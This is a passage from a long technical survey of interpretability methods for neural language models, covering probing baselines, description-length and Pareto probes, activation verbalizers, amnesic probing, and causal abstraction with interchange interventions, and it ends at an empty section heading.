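In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this definition to answer the argument for mutual information. Since mutual information is the same for every lossless encoding of a sentence, they conclude that probing was never meant to estimate it. They treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property.

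They also found a fault in the usual way of comparing with a baseline. If activations hold only what the word itself leaves open, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence, a probe given only the word will score higher than a probe on the activations, because few words are ambiguous. Subtracting the word probe's score from the activation probe's score then gives a negative number, even though the activations hold something that the word does not. The control functions of the mutual-information camp have the same weakness in practice, because they involve training one probe on the activations and a separate one on the baseline.

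Conditional probing gives the baseline B to both probes. One sees B with zeros in place of the activations R, and the other sees B and R together:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

The second probe can always ignore R, so the true difference can't be negative, though an estimate from limited data still might be.

Hewitt and colleagues applied this to ELMo, using its context-free word vectors as the baseline and linear functions that output probabilities as the family. They measured these amounts, in bits:

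| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Subtraction: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second because words are easier to identify from the first. When both probes are also given the word, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.01, so they were largely right. The first layer is still slightly ahead, whereas the second had scored higher on selectivity.

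The choice of method mattered more on RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT with twelve layers above its word vectors. With subtraction, information about parts of speech seemed to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word decays, while what the network adds from context lasts into much deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods led to the same conclusions.

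### Description length

Usable information depends only on the best probe in the family, however hard that probe is to find. This is a problem for control tasks because a large MLP can learn nearly all the random tags, which gives them high usable information for that family too. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore also count the effort of finding the probe.

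They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, that Bob has only the activations, and that Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the method called online coding, the two first agree on a probe's architecture, its starting weights and its training procedure. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any model, which costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, for each of the 45 part-of-speech tags. Both then train the probe on those labels and end up with identical copies. Alice uses her copy to encode the next block, up to 0.2% of the data, and a label to which the probe gives the probability p costs her −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far, use the new probe for the labels up to 0.4%, and continue in this way, roughly doubling the data each time. The total length is

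L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K the number of possible labels, and pᵢ the probe trained on the first i blocks. Alice never sends the probe's weights. If a few examples are enough to reveal the pattern, the later blocks are cheap, so a short code means that the probe learned quickly as well as accurately.

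Voita and Titov tested an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo, using the same real and random tags as Hewitt and Liang. Layer 0 is the word vectors, and code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Code length: real tags | Code length: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
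| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was 75% longer. On the other layers, it was five to six times as long, although the accuracies were less than eight points apart. Code length also clearly separates layers 1 and 2, whose order by accuracy changed with the random seed used in training. On the real tags, the code is shorter for layer 1, which is also usually the more accurate layer. But the gap between real and random tags is wider on layer 2, as it is when measured by selectivity, so the old disagreement about ELMo's layers remains when code length is used.

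Another method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Alice sends each weight only as precisely as the task requires, and the number of bits depends on how far the weights stray from a distribution that she and Bob agreed on beforehand. Training prunes units that take more bits to send than they save. On ELMo's first layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had looked for a small enough probe by trial and error, whereas here training determines the size.

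Voita and Titov report that code lengths, unlike accuracies, are stable across probe settings, so there is no need to search for the right settings. This is true of the real tags, whose online code for layer 2 ranged only from 107,000 to 116,000 bits over ten MLPs of different sizes. The layer 2 code for the random tags varied much more, from 696,000 to over a million bits. The comparison was still stable, since the real tags had the shorter code on every layer in all ten settings.

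They also compared ELMo with a version in which random matrices replaced all the weights above the word vectors. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, first-layer accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, while the online codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits long, respectively. The variational code on layer 2 went against the general pattern when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. It was longer for the trained network (56,800 bits) than for the random one (54,300), whereas the online code was shorter for the trained network (55,000 bits, compared with 65,000). The choice of estimator can therefore change which network has the shorter code, even though both codes are supposed to estimate the same quantity.

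### Whether the test data was the problem

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute much of the trouble with accuracy to the data. They examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe labels one or two stretches of text using their activations. Many test items also appeared in the training data, always with the same label, so a probe could label them correctly by memorizing them. Looking up such items solved between 3% and 98% of a test set, depending on the dataset, with the highest shares in part-of-speech tagging.

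When they removed these items, ordinary probes separated trained from random networks much better. On one part-of-speech dataset, an MLP probe scored 84% on trained BERT and 49% on random BERT. Their figures imply that these scores were about 97% and 83% before the removal. But on a dataset about which words depend on which, a linear probe didn't separate trained RoBERTa (63.9%) from the random version (64.2%), though an MLP did (86% and 81%).

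Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that description-length probes are not "inherently better". In the standard theory, a model with p parameters fitted to n examples costs about

(p / 2) log n

bits, whatever the examples are. Two networks probed with the same family on the same number of words would then have the same model cost, and the code lengths would differ only in how well the probes fit.

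This reasoning holds for small probes and large datasets, but the probes in Voita and Titov's main experiment had about two million weights and were trained on fewer than one million labelled words. The formula would assign these probes about 20 million bits, roughly four times what it takes to send all the labels without a model. The measured codes were far shorter, so the formula doesn't describe them. Online coding also includes the bits used while n is still small, which is when real and random tags differ most.

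The more practical half of the objection is stronger. If researchers know which items a probe can memorise, they can remove those items and use an ordinary probe. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say their paper is not a general criticism of description-length probes. These probes remain in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

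### Accuracy against complexity

Description length adds a probe's errors and its complexity into one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measure them separately. They train many probes on the same activations and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a curve. If one network's curve lies above another's at every complexity plotted, its activations are better for every observer in that range. If the curves cross, which network's activations are better depends on how complex a probe the observer can use.

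The ends of the curve explain why neither side in the earlier debate could settle on one probe. The simplest probes do best on one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. At the other end, looking for the most accurate probe amounts to building a good part-of-speech tagger, which reveals little about the activations.

Drawing a curve requires a scale of complexity, and Pimentel and colleagues tried several. A linear probe multiplies the activations by a matrix, which stretches them along perpendicular directions. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum. A probe that uses one direction with a factor of 10 has rank 1 and norm 10, while one that uses three directions with a factor of 1 each has rank 3 and norm 3, so the first is simpler by rank but the second is simpler by norm.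 The norm also depends on the scale of the activations. If a network's activations were twice as large, a probe with weights half as large would make the same predictions with half the norm and the same rank.

Their third scale works for any kind of probe. They shuffle the labels, train the probe on them, and use its accuracy on that training data to measure how well it can memorise. They applied this scale to MLPs of up to five layers.

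To compare whole curves, they calculate the area under each one. These are the areas for part-of-speech labelling, with BERT first and fastText, the set of context-free word vectors, second:

| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Memorising shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
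| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 |

Only English and Turkish have the same leader in all three columns, BERT in one and fastText in the other. Several differences are too small to trust without error bars. The change in ranking is clearer for Finnish, where fastText leads by 0.04 under the nuclear norm and trails by 0.02 under rank. The area also depends on where the scale ends, and because the nuclear norm has no upper limit, Pimentel and colleagues cut it off at 400. They recommend showing the curves alongside any area reported.

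They warn that a researcher's choice of complexity measure "will impact their scientific findings". One reason they give is that the measures constrain probes in different ways. A limit on rank makes some probes impossible, while a penalty on the nuclear norm leaves every linear probe possible and only steers training towards some of them. They give the same warning about description length, because the variational code needs a prior over weights, and a researcher could pick one that favours whichever probes they like.

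They themselves conclude that part-of-speech labelling is too easy a test. A dictionary that returns each word's most common tag is right 86% of the time in English. When they had probes reconstruct a sentence's full grammatical tree, BERT's area in English was 0.57 and fastText's was 0.40. In Marathi, however, fastText still led by 0.27 to 0.25.

### Structure that a limited observer can extract

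Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the observer's computing time instead of the family of functions, and separate what the observer can learn from what looks random. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E stands for the average. The first term is the cost of describing the pattern, and the second is the cost of the data once the pattern is known. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, and the second term at P* is its time-bounded entropy.

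In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the final state of a row of 64 cells from its initial state. Each cell is on or off, and a fixed rule updates it 48 times based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted everything, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, which means high entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, and epiplexity was high. For an observer with unlimited time, all three rules are equally simple, because a very short program computes each of them exactly.

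Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity for data and use it to choose training data, so it doesn't measure a network's activations. But they also define a conditional version for predicting a label Y from an image X, and activations could replace the image. The epiplexity would then be the length of the best fast program for reading the property from the activations. Voita and Titov already estimate something similar. They subtract the whole dataset's code length under the final probe from the online code length, and treat the rest as the code length of the probe itself. The simpler of Finzi and colleagues' two estimators applies the same subtraction to a language model's training curve.

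If someone did carry the idea over, a low epiplexity would be ambiguous. In the two-bit example, an observer limited to logistic regression and given only x₁ and x₂ can do no better than a program that always answers ½. If the observer is also given x₁x₂, the best program just reads that number. Both programs are very short, so epiplexity is low in both cases, and only the entropy shows that the first observer has learned nothing while the second has learned everything.

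Epiplexity typically grows with the computing time allowed, and estimates of it also depend on the estimator used. The simpler estimator usually gives values several times larger than the more rigorous one, which trains a student model on text generated by a teacher model and counts the bits needed to specify that text. The two mostly rank datasets in a similar order, but Finzi and colleagues say this isn't guaranteed.

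### Whether this makes readings arbitrary

Although different observers get different readings, researchers can't report whatever they like. Once they declare V, anyone can check the usable information and get the same value, just as anyone can check a length once its unit is stated.

Usable information is easier to check than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information. For linear functions of limited size, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. The bound is looser for very flexible families. The proof assumes that we find the function in the family that best fits our data. This is realistic for logistic regression but not certain for an MLP, so for MLPs it is safer to declare the training procedure as well.

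The charge is stronger against the choice of V. A researcher could try many families and publish only the one under which a favoured layer scores best, and every number in the paper would still be correct. Hewitt and colleagues ask researchers to justify their choice of family with reasons from outside the experiment. A researcher has such a reason when there is a real observer to match, such as an engineer who plans to run a linear detector on a model's activations and wants to know how well it can work. A reason is harder to find when the observer is meant to represent the network's own later layers, because nobody knows in advance which functions of the activations those layers compute.

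### Language models that describe activations

Some recent probes are themselves language models. A researcher inserts activations from a target model into a second model and asks it about them in plain words. The answers are easy to read and can cover almost anything. But the second model encodes a great deal of knowledge of its own, so it is a more flexible probe than any MLP discussed so far.

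Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into the describing model without further training. LIT inserts the activations of all the tokens, after training the describing model to answer questions about them. The test questions were about facts of six kinds, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, the researchers gave the describing model the original text and the question, with no activations at all. The target and the describing model were copies of the same model, and these are the average shares of correct answers:

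| What the describing model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, through LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, through Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the activations gave no advantage over the text, but the results varied by task. With Llama, LIT was better than the text alone on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and worse on the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). The comparison has the weakness that conditional probing was designed to avoid, because the baseline had only the text and the describer had only the activations. Testing a describer with both would show what the activations add.

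The settings also mattered a great deal. Patchscopes normally inserts an activation at each layer of the describing model in turn and counts the answer as correct if it appears in any output. When Li and colleagues used only one source layer and one insertion layer, its score on athletes' sports fell from 0.73 to 0.22.

They then checked whether a describer could be working from the input text without having been given it. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, and gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, although LIT kept its lead on questions about athletes. The activations therefore contain enough of the text to account for most of the describer's success. Correct answers on these questions can't rule out that the describer reconstructs the text internally,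 though this result doesn't prove that it does.

In the experiments so far, the target and the describer had learned the same facts, so nobody could tell which model's knowledge an answer came from. Li and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two models' knowledge differed. When the describer had learned facts that the target hadn't, it often answered from its own knowledge and wrongly attributed those facts to the target. They trace this to the describer's expressiveness, the same property that let Hewitt and Liang's large MLP learn random tags. Random tags revealed the problem in the MLP because no probe could have learned them in advance, and facts that only one of the two models has learned can reveal it in a describer.

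## The view that only interventions show what a model uses

Probes measure what someone could extract from a network's activations, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers who want to explain behaviour have therefore argued that probe results are irrelevant, and that we can find out what a network uses only by changing its activations and observing the output.

### Properties that are readable but unused

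Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made a property useless for a task and checked whether a probe could still find it. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They took a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help a network judge them. They built similar sets with only singular subjects and only singular objects. They trained the same kinds of network on these sets and, for comparison, on equally large samples from the full collection. They then trained an MLP probe to tell past from present, or singular from plural, in new sentences. No word that reveals the answer appeared in both the probe's training and test data, so memorising words couldn't help.

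These are the probe's accuracies, in per cent, for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Trained on mixed sentences | Trained with the property constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

For the other networks, the two accuracies never differed by more than three points. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the averaging network started from random word vectors, its tense accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, whether tense had varied in the training data made almost no difference.

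One weakness is that a program sorted the sentences by tense and agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues generated strings of the letters a and b and trained a network to judge whether two strings start with the same letter. They inserted a c, which was irrelevant to the answer, at a random place in half of the strings. A probe still detected the c well above chance, though less accurately when the network had fewer units.

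So networks keep information that their training never required. This doesn't show what they do with it. The networks trained only on past-tense pairs had no reason to use tense, but nobody tested whether tense influenced their answers to other sentences.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by deleting a property from BERT's activations and measuring how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property and removed the directions it relied on. For a single direction w of length one, the step is

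h → h − (w · h) w

which leaves the activations h with no component along w. They then trained a new classifier on what remained, removed its directions too, and continued until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always giving the most common label.

Deleting anything from the activations may do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. If the random deletion does as much damage as the targeted one, there is no evidence that BERT uses the property. In the main experiment, they made the deletions just before the final word-prediction step. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and without any deletion it was right 94% of the time.

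| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
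| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe finds phrase boundaries easily (always giving the most common label is right about 59% of the time), but deleting them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. They also report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with the damage done by deletion. That is weak evidence on its own, because a test of six properties could miss even a fairly strong correlation. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since a single readable but unused property is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use what a probe can read.

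The results for grammatical relations are much less clear. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and the network could hardly predict anything after 738 random ones were removed. In another check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained the final step. This restored word prediction for the other properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the deletion had also removed something else.

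The results also changed with the input. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the words hidden. Deleting information about where phrases end then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.4. This suggests a small use, where the first experiment had shown none. For grammatical relations, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of deletion, so by the rule above the evidence of use disappeared.

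The method also depends on a probe family, because it uses linear classifiers to find what to delete. This is reasonable just before the final step, because in this experiment that step only multiplies the activations by a matrix of word vectors, but it is riskier in the middle of the network. With the words visible, Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse parts of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn, and probes on later layers recovered most of the information, with accuracies only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers must have rebuilt it from something the linear classifiers had missed. In the two-bit example, logistic regression finds nothing to delete from the two-number activations, so a deletion based on it would suggest that "differ" is unused even if the next layer compares the bits. Elazar and colleagues say that what they remove only approximates the property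 and that readers should be careful about causal conclusions.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Deleting a property can show that it matters, but not how the network uses it. Causal abstraction tests whether the network follows a particular algorithm by checking whether interventions on the network have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

In the indirect object identification task, a model is given text such as "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to" and should continue with "Anna". One algorithm for this task has a single intermediate variable, the order of the names. In the order ABBA, as in this example, the person mentioned second does the giving and the answer is A, while in the order ABAB, the person mentioned first does the giving and the answer is B.

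The researcher next specifies where the network stores this variable. An alignment map φ converts a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of these coordinates to the variable. The map must be invertible so that the researcher can convert new coordinates back into activations.

An interchange intervention then runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces the variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source:

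h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

The network continues its computation from h′. Suppose the base is the sentence about Anna and Ben, whose order is ABBA, and the source is "Carl and Dora baked a cake. Carl gave it to", whose order is ABAB. The algorithm would combine the base's names with the source's order and answer "Ben". If the network stores the order in those coordinates, its answer should change from "Anna" to "Ben", not to "Dora". The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often such predictions are correct.

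In early work the coordinates were single neurons, so φ left the activations unchanged. But networks often spread a variable over many neurons. In distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues, φ is a rotation of the activations, φ(h) = Wh, where the matrix W preserves lengths and angles. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts W until the patched network gives the answers that the algorithm predicts, so W, like a probe, is fitted to the expected answers. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs.

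In the two-bit example, suppose a layer holds only x₁ and x₂, and a later MLP computes |x₁ − x₂| and outputs "differ" if the result is above 1. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to x₁ + x₂ and another proportional to x₁ − x₂. We assign the difference to the variable "differ". With (+1, +1) as the base and (+1, −1) as the source, the patched activations have the base's sum of 2 and the source's difference of 2, so they are (2, 0). The network then outputs "differ", as predicted, because |2 − 0| = 2. This works for every pair of base and source inputs, so IIA is 100% on a layer where no linear probe exceeds 75% accuracy.

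However, no input produces the state (2, 0). A network that multiplied x₁ by x₂ and output "differ" for a negative product would be just as accurate on real inputs. On (2, 0) its product would be 0, so it would output "same" and the prediction would fail. IIA therefore depends partly on how later layers process states that never occur in normal use.

High IIA also doesn't show which part of a network represents each of an algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that the network and the algorithm can agree perfectly under matching interventions while this remains unknown. Locating the algorithm's variables requires a definition that divides the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm, so that intervening on a block corresponds to intervening on its variable.

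### Maps that fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, the test no longer distinguishes between algorithms.

In the two-bit example, let φ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₁x₂) and assign the second coordinate to "differ". To patch a base, we keep its x₁, take the product from the source, and divide that product by x₁ to recover x₂. With the same base and source as before, this gives (+1, −1), an ordinary state that any network able to do the task will classify as "differ". IIA is 100% for both the network that subtracts and the one that multiplies, although neither has compared the bits at this layer and the comparison comes from φ, which computes x₁x₂.

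The theorem extends this to every algorithm for a task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

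If different inputs always produce different activations, φ can in principle recover the input from the activations. It can then compute whatever the algorithm would compute, write the result into the variable's coordinates, and keep everything else it needs in the remaining coordinates. Because each output can be produced by some activations, φ⁻¹ can map patched coordinates to activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The network contributes only distinct activations for each input and some activations that lead to each output.

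The assumption about unique activations is the same one that made mutual information useless for comparing networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy it, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. But the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not whether anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as extreme overfitting. The theorem also doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task.

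They therefore tested untrained networks, using reversible neural networks as nonlinear maps. In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives four short vectors and has to judge whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" matches the answer to "are the last two equal?". On a trained three-layer network, nonlinear maps gave IIA close to its maximum in every layer. Rotations gave much lower IIA in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as in the original DAS experiments, which could have been taken to mean that the third layer no longer represents the equalities. On a network with random weights, the most complex nonlinear map still reached over 80% IIA, compared with about 50% for guessing.

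The result for indirect object identification was stronger. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only those with at least 160 million learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Simpler nonlinear maps reached that level only later in training, and rotations came close to it only at the end.

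Sutter and colleagues could not fit every algorithm in practice. For hierarchical equality, they also tried an algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. They think their nonlinear map was too small, since the layer seems to encode the first vector.

### Whether linear maps solve the problem

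The maps also worked on test pairs that weren't in the training data, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. However, IIA was low when the test sentences for indirect object identification used none of the names from the training sentences. A map that had found where the model stores the order of names should work for any names, so this one had probably learned something about the particular names. It resembles a probe that succeeds on a control task by memorising a tag for each word. Sutter and colleagues make the same comparison, and regard the choice of alignment map as a new form of the old dispute over probe capacity.

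They recommend deciding case by case. If there is reason to believe that a network encodes a variable linearly, it makes sense to allow only linear maps. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no principle for doing so. In their experiments, IIA under rotations rose with the model's own performance, while the eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout. They say this inclines them to favour the linear account, but that they can't justify it formally. The pattern is still useful evidence, because on this task rotations pass the comparison with an untrained network and the eight-layer map fails it. But rotations sometimes gave a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task themselves.

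*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the theorem alongside an older problem in philosophy. If we may map a system's states to a computation's states however we like, then almost any physical system, even a wall, implements almost any computation. The usual solution is to restrict the mappings, and the paper connects the question of linearity to the question of which operations on a network should count as evidence. It reports no known example of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly nonlinear representations.

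Whether this is reassuring depends partly on what "linear" means. Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this as evidence against linear representation, while *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* counts it as a linear feature with more than one dimension. The second description is more relevant to DAS, which can use a rotation to isolate the plane containing the circle and then swap both coordinates, so the circle is a problem only for researchers who assume that every variable occupies a single direction.

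But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also go wrong, by combining causally unrelated features into a direction that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In the paper's harder tasks, rotations failed to find meaningful representations. Adding a more general linear map to the rotation made the method more flexible, but also made it possible for the gender of a sentence's subject to control whether the verb was singular or plural, even though the two are unrelated in English. The paper still recommends using flexible maps when simple ones fail, and then checking whether the pathway they find is spurious.

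### Patching through a dormant pathway

Two years before the theorem, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that linear interventions can mislead. Patching a subspace, which is a set of directions in the activations, can produce the expected change in behaviour through a pathway that is normally dormant.

A network with three activations shows how. For an input x of +1 or −1, let the activations be h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and let the output be 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x because h₃ does. Changing h₁ has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would affect it, but h₂ is zero for both inputs. Suppose we patch along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, with x = −1 as the base and x = +1 as the source.

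| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Base after the patch | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The source is 2 higher than the base in h₁ and equal to it in h₂, so patching along the combined direction adds 1 to each. The output then becomes +1, as if we had found where the network stores x. But the patch never touched h₃, the only activation the network uses. It changed the output because the difference in h₁ pushed h₂ out of its usual state.

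According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a patch rather than a basic flaw in the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on how we define causes. In the example, if a cause is anything whose change would change the output, then h₂ is a cause and the patch correctly identifies it. But if a cause must carry x to the output on ordinary inputs, then the cause is h₃ and the patch is misleading. Explaining a model's normal behaviour requires the narrower definition, though the dormant pathway may be just as good for someone who only wants to control the model.

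In this example, patching h₁ and h₂ separately easily exposes the problem. Replacing h₁ alone has no effect because the network ignores it, and replacing h₂ alone has no effect because its value is 0 for both inputs. Only patching along the direction that combines them has an effect. Such checks are harder in a real model, where nobody knows in advance how to split a direction into an ignored part and a dormant one.

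### What a causal claim has to state

In each of the problems with rotations, flexible maps and dormant pathways, an intervention had the predicted effect, but more than one explanation fitted the result. Statisticians say that evidence identifies a cause if it rules out the alternatives, which it usually does only under certain assumptions. For patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. DAS relies on its search finding a real alignment rather than creating one, and deletion relies on removing all of the property.

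Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether researchers state these assumptions. They examined ten papers about circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction, patching and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and three did so in part. The other two were about how such methods fail.

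The sample is small, Lin and Liu chose it deliberately, and only one person coded it, so it can't show how common the practice is. They added a larger audit of 30 papers with two coders. Again no paper had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract rarely reveals which sections a paper contains, so the absence of a dedicated section in all 30 adds little evidence. The coders also agreed only weakly on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

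The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu want papers to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if they were false. Running DAS on an untrained network is one such test, because high IIA there means the search can create an alignment. Lin and Liu accept that the lists could become a formality, and they exempt papers that make no causal claims.

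Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, focus on matching claims to the kind of evidence behind them. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that two things go together, changing one to see what happens to the other, and asking what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence of one kind doesn't by itself support a claim of a more demanding kind.

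Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the model may not be representing or computing it there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that intervention works on the prompts tested. It doesn't follow that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention would work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. If the model complied with a harmful prompt, a researcher might also ask which change to its activations would have made it refuse, but the answer would apply only to that prompt.

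Joshi and colleagues consider claims about what would have happened largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed and observe the result. Their warning applies better to claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had considered the request harmless. To test such a claim, the researcher has to know which change to the activations changes that concept and nothing else. As we saw, a rotation or a nonlinear map can get this wrong and still achieve high IIA.

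Joshi and colleagues also accept that what we can identify depends on which interactions are available. Two iron filings can look and weigh the same when only one is magnetised, and we need a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's examples, no analysis of those examples can separate them. This puts Joshi and colleagues closer to the supporters of usable information than the emphasis on interventions suggests, because their results also describe both the model and what someone can do to it.

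## Dimension and parameter complexity under different estimators

Some measures of a network depend only on how its activations spread out, or on how its loss changes when its parameters move. They don't require a researcher to choose a property, as training a probe does, or to propose an algorithm, as testing one by patching does. This makes them the best candidates for measurements that describe the model alone. We can test whether they do by keeping the model fixed and changing the estimator.

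### Participation ratio

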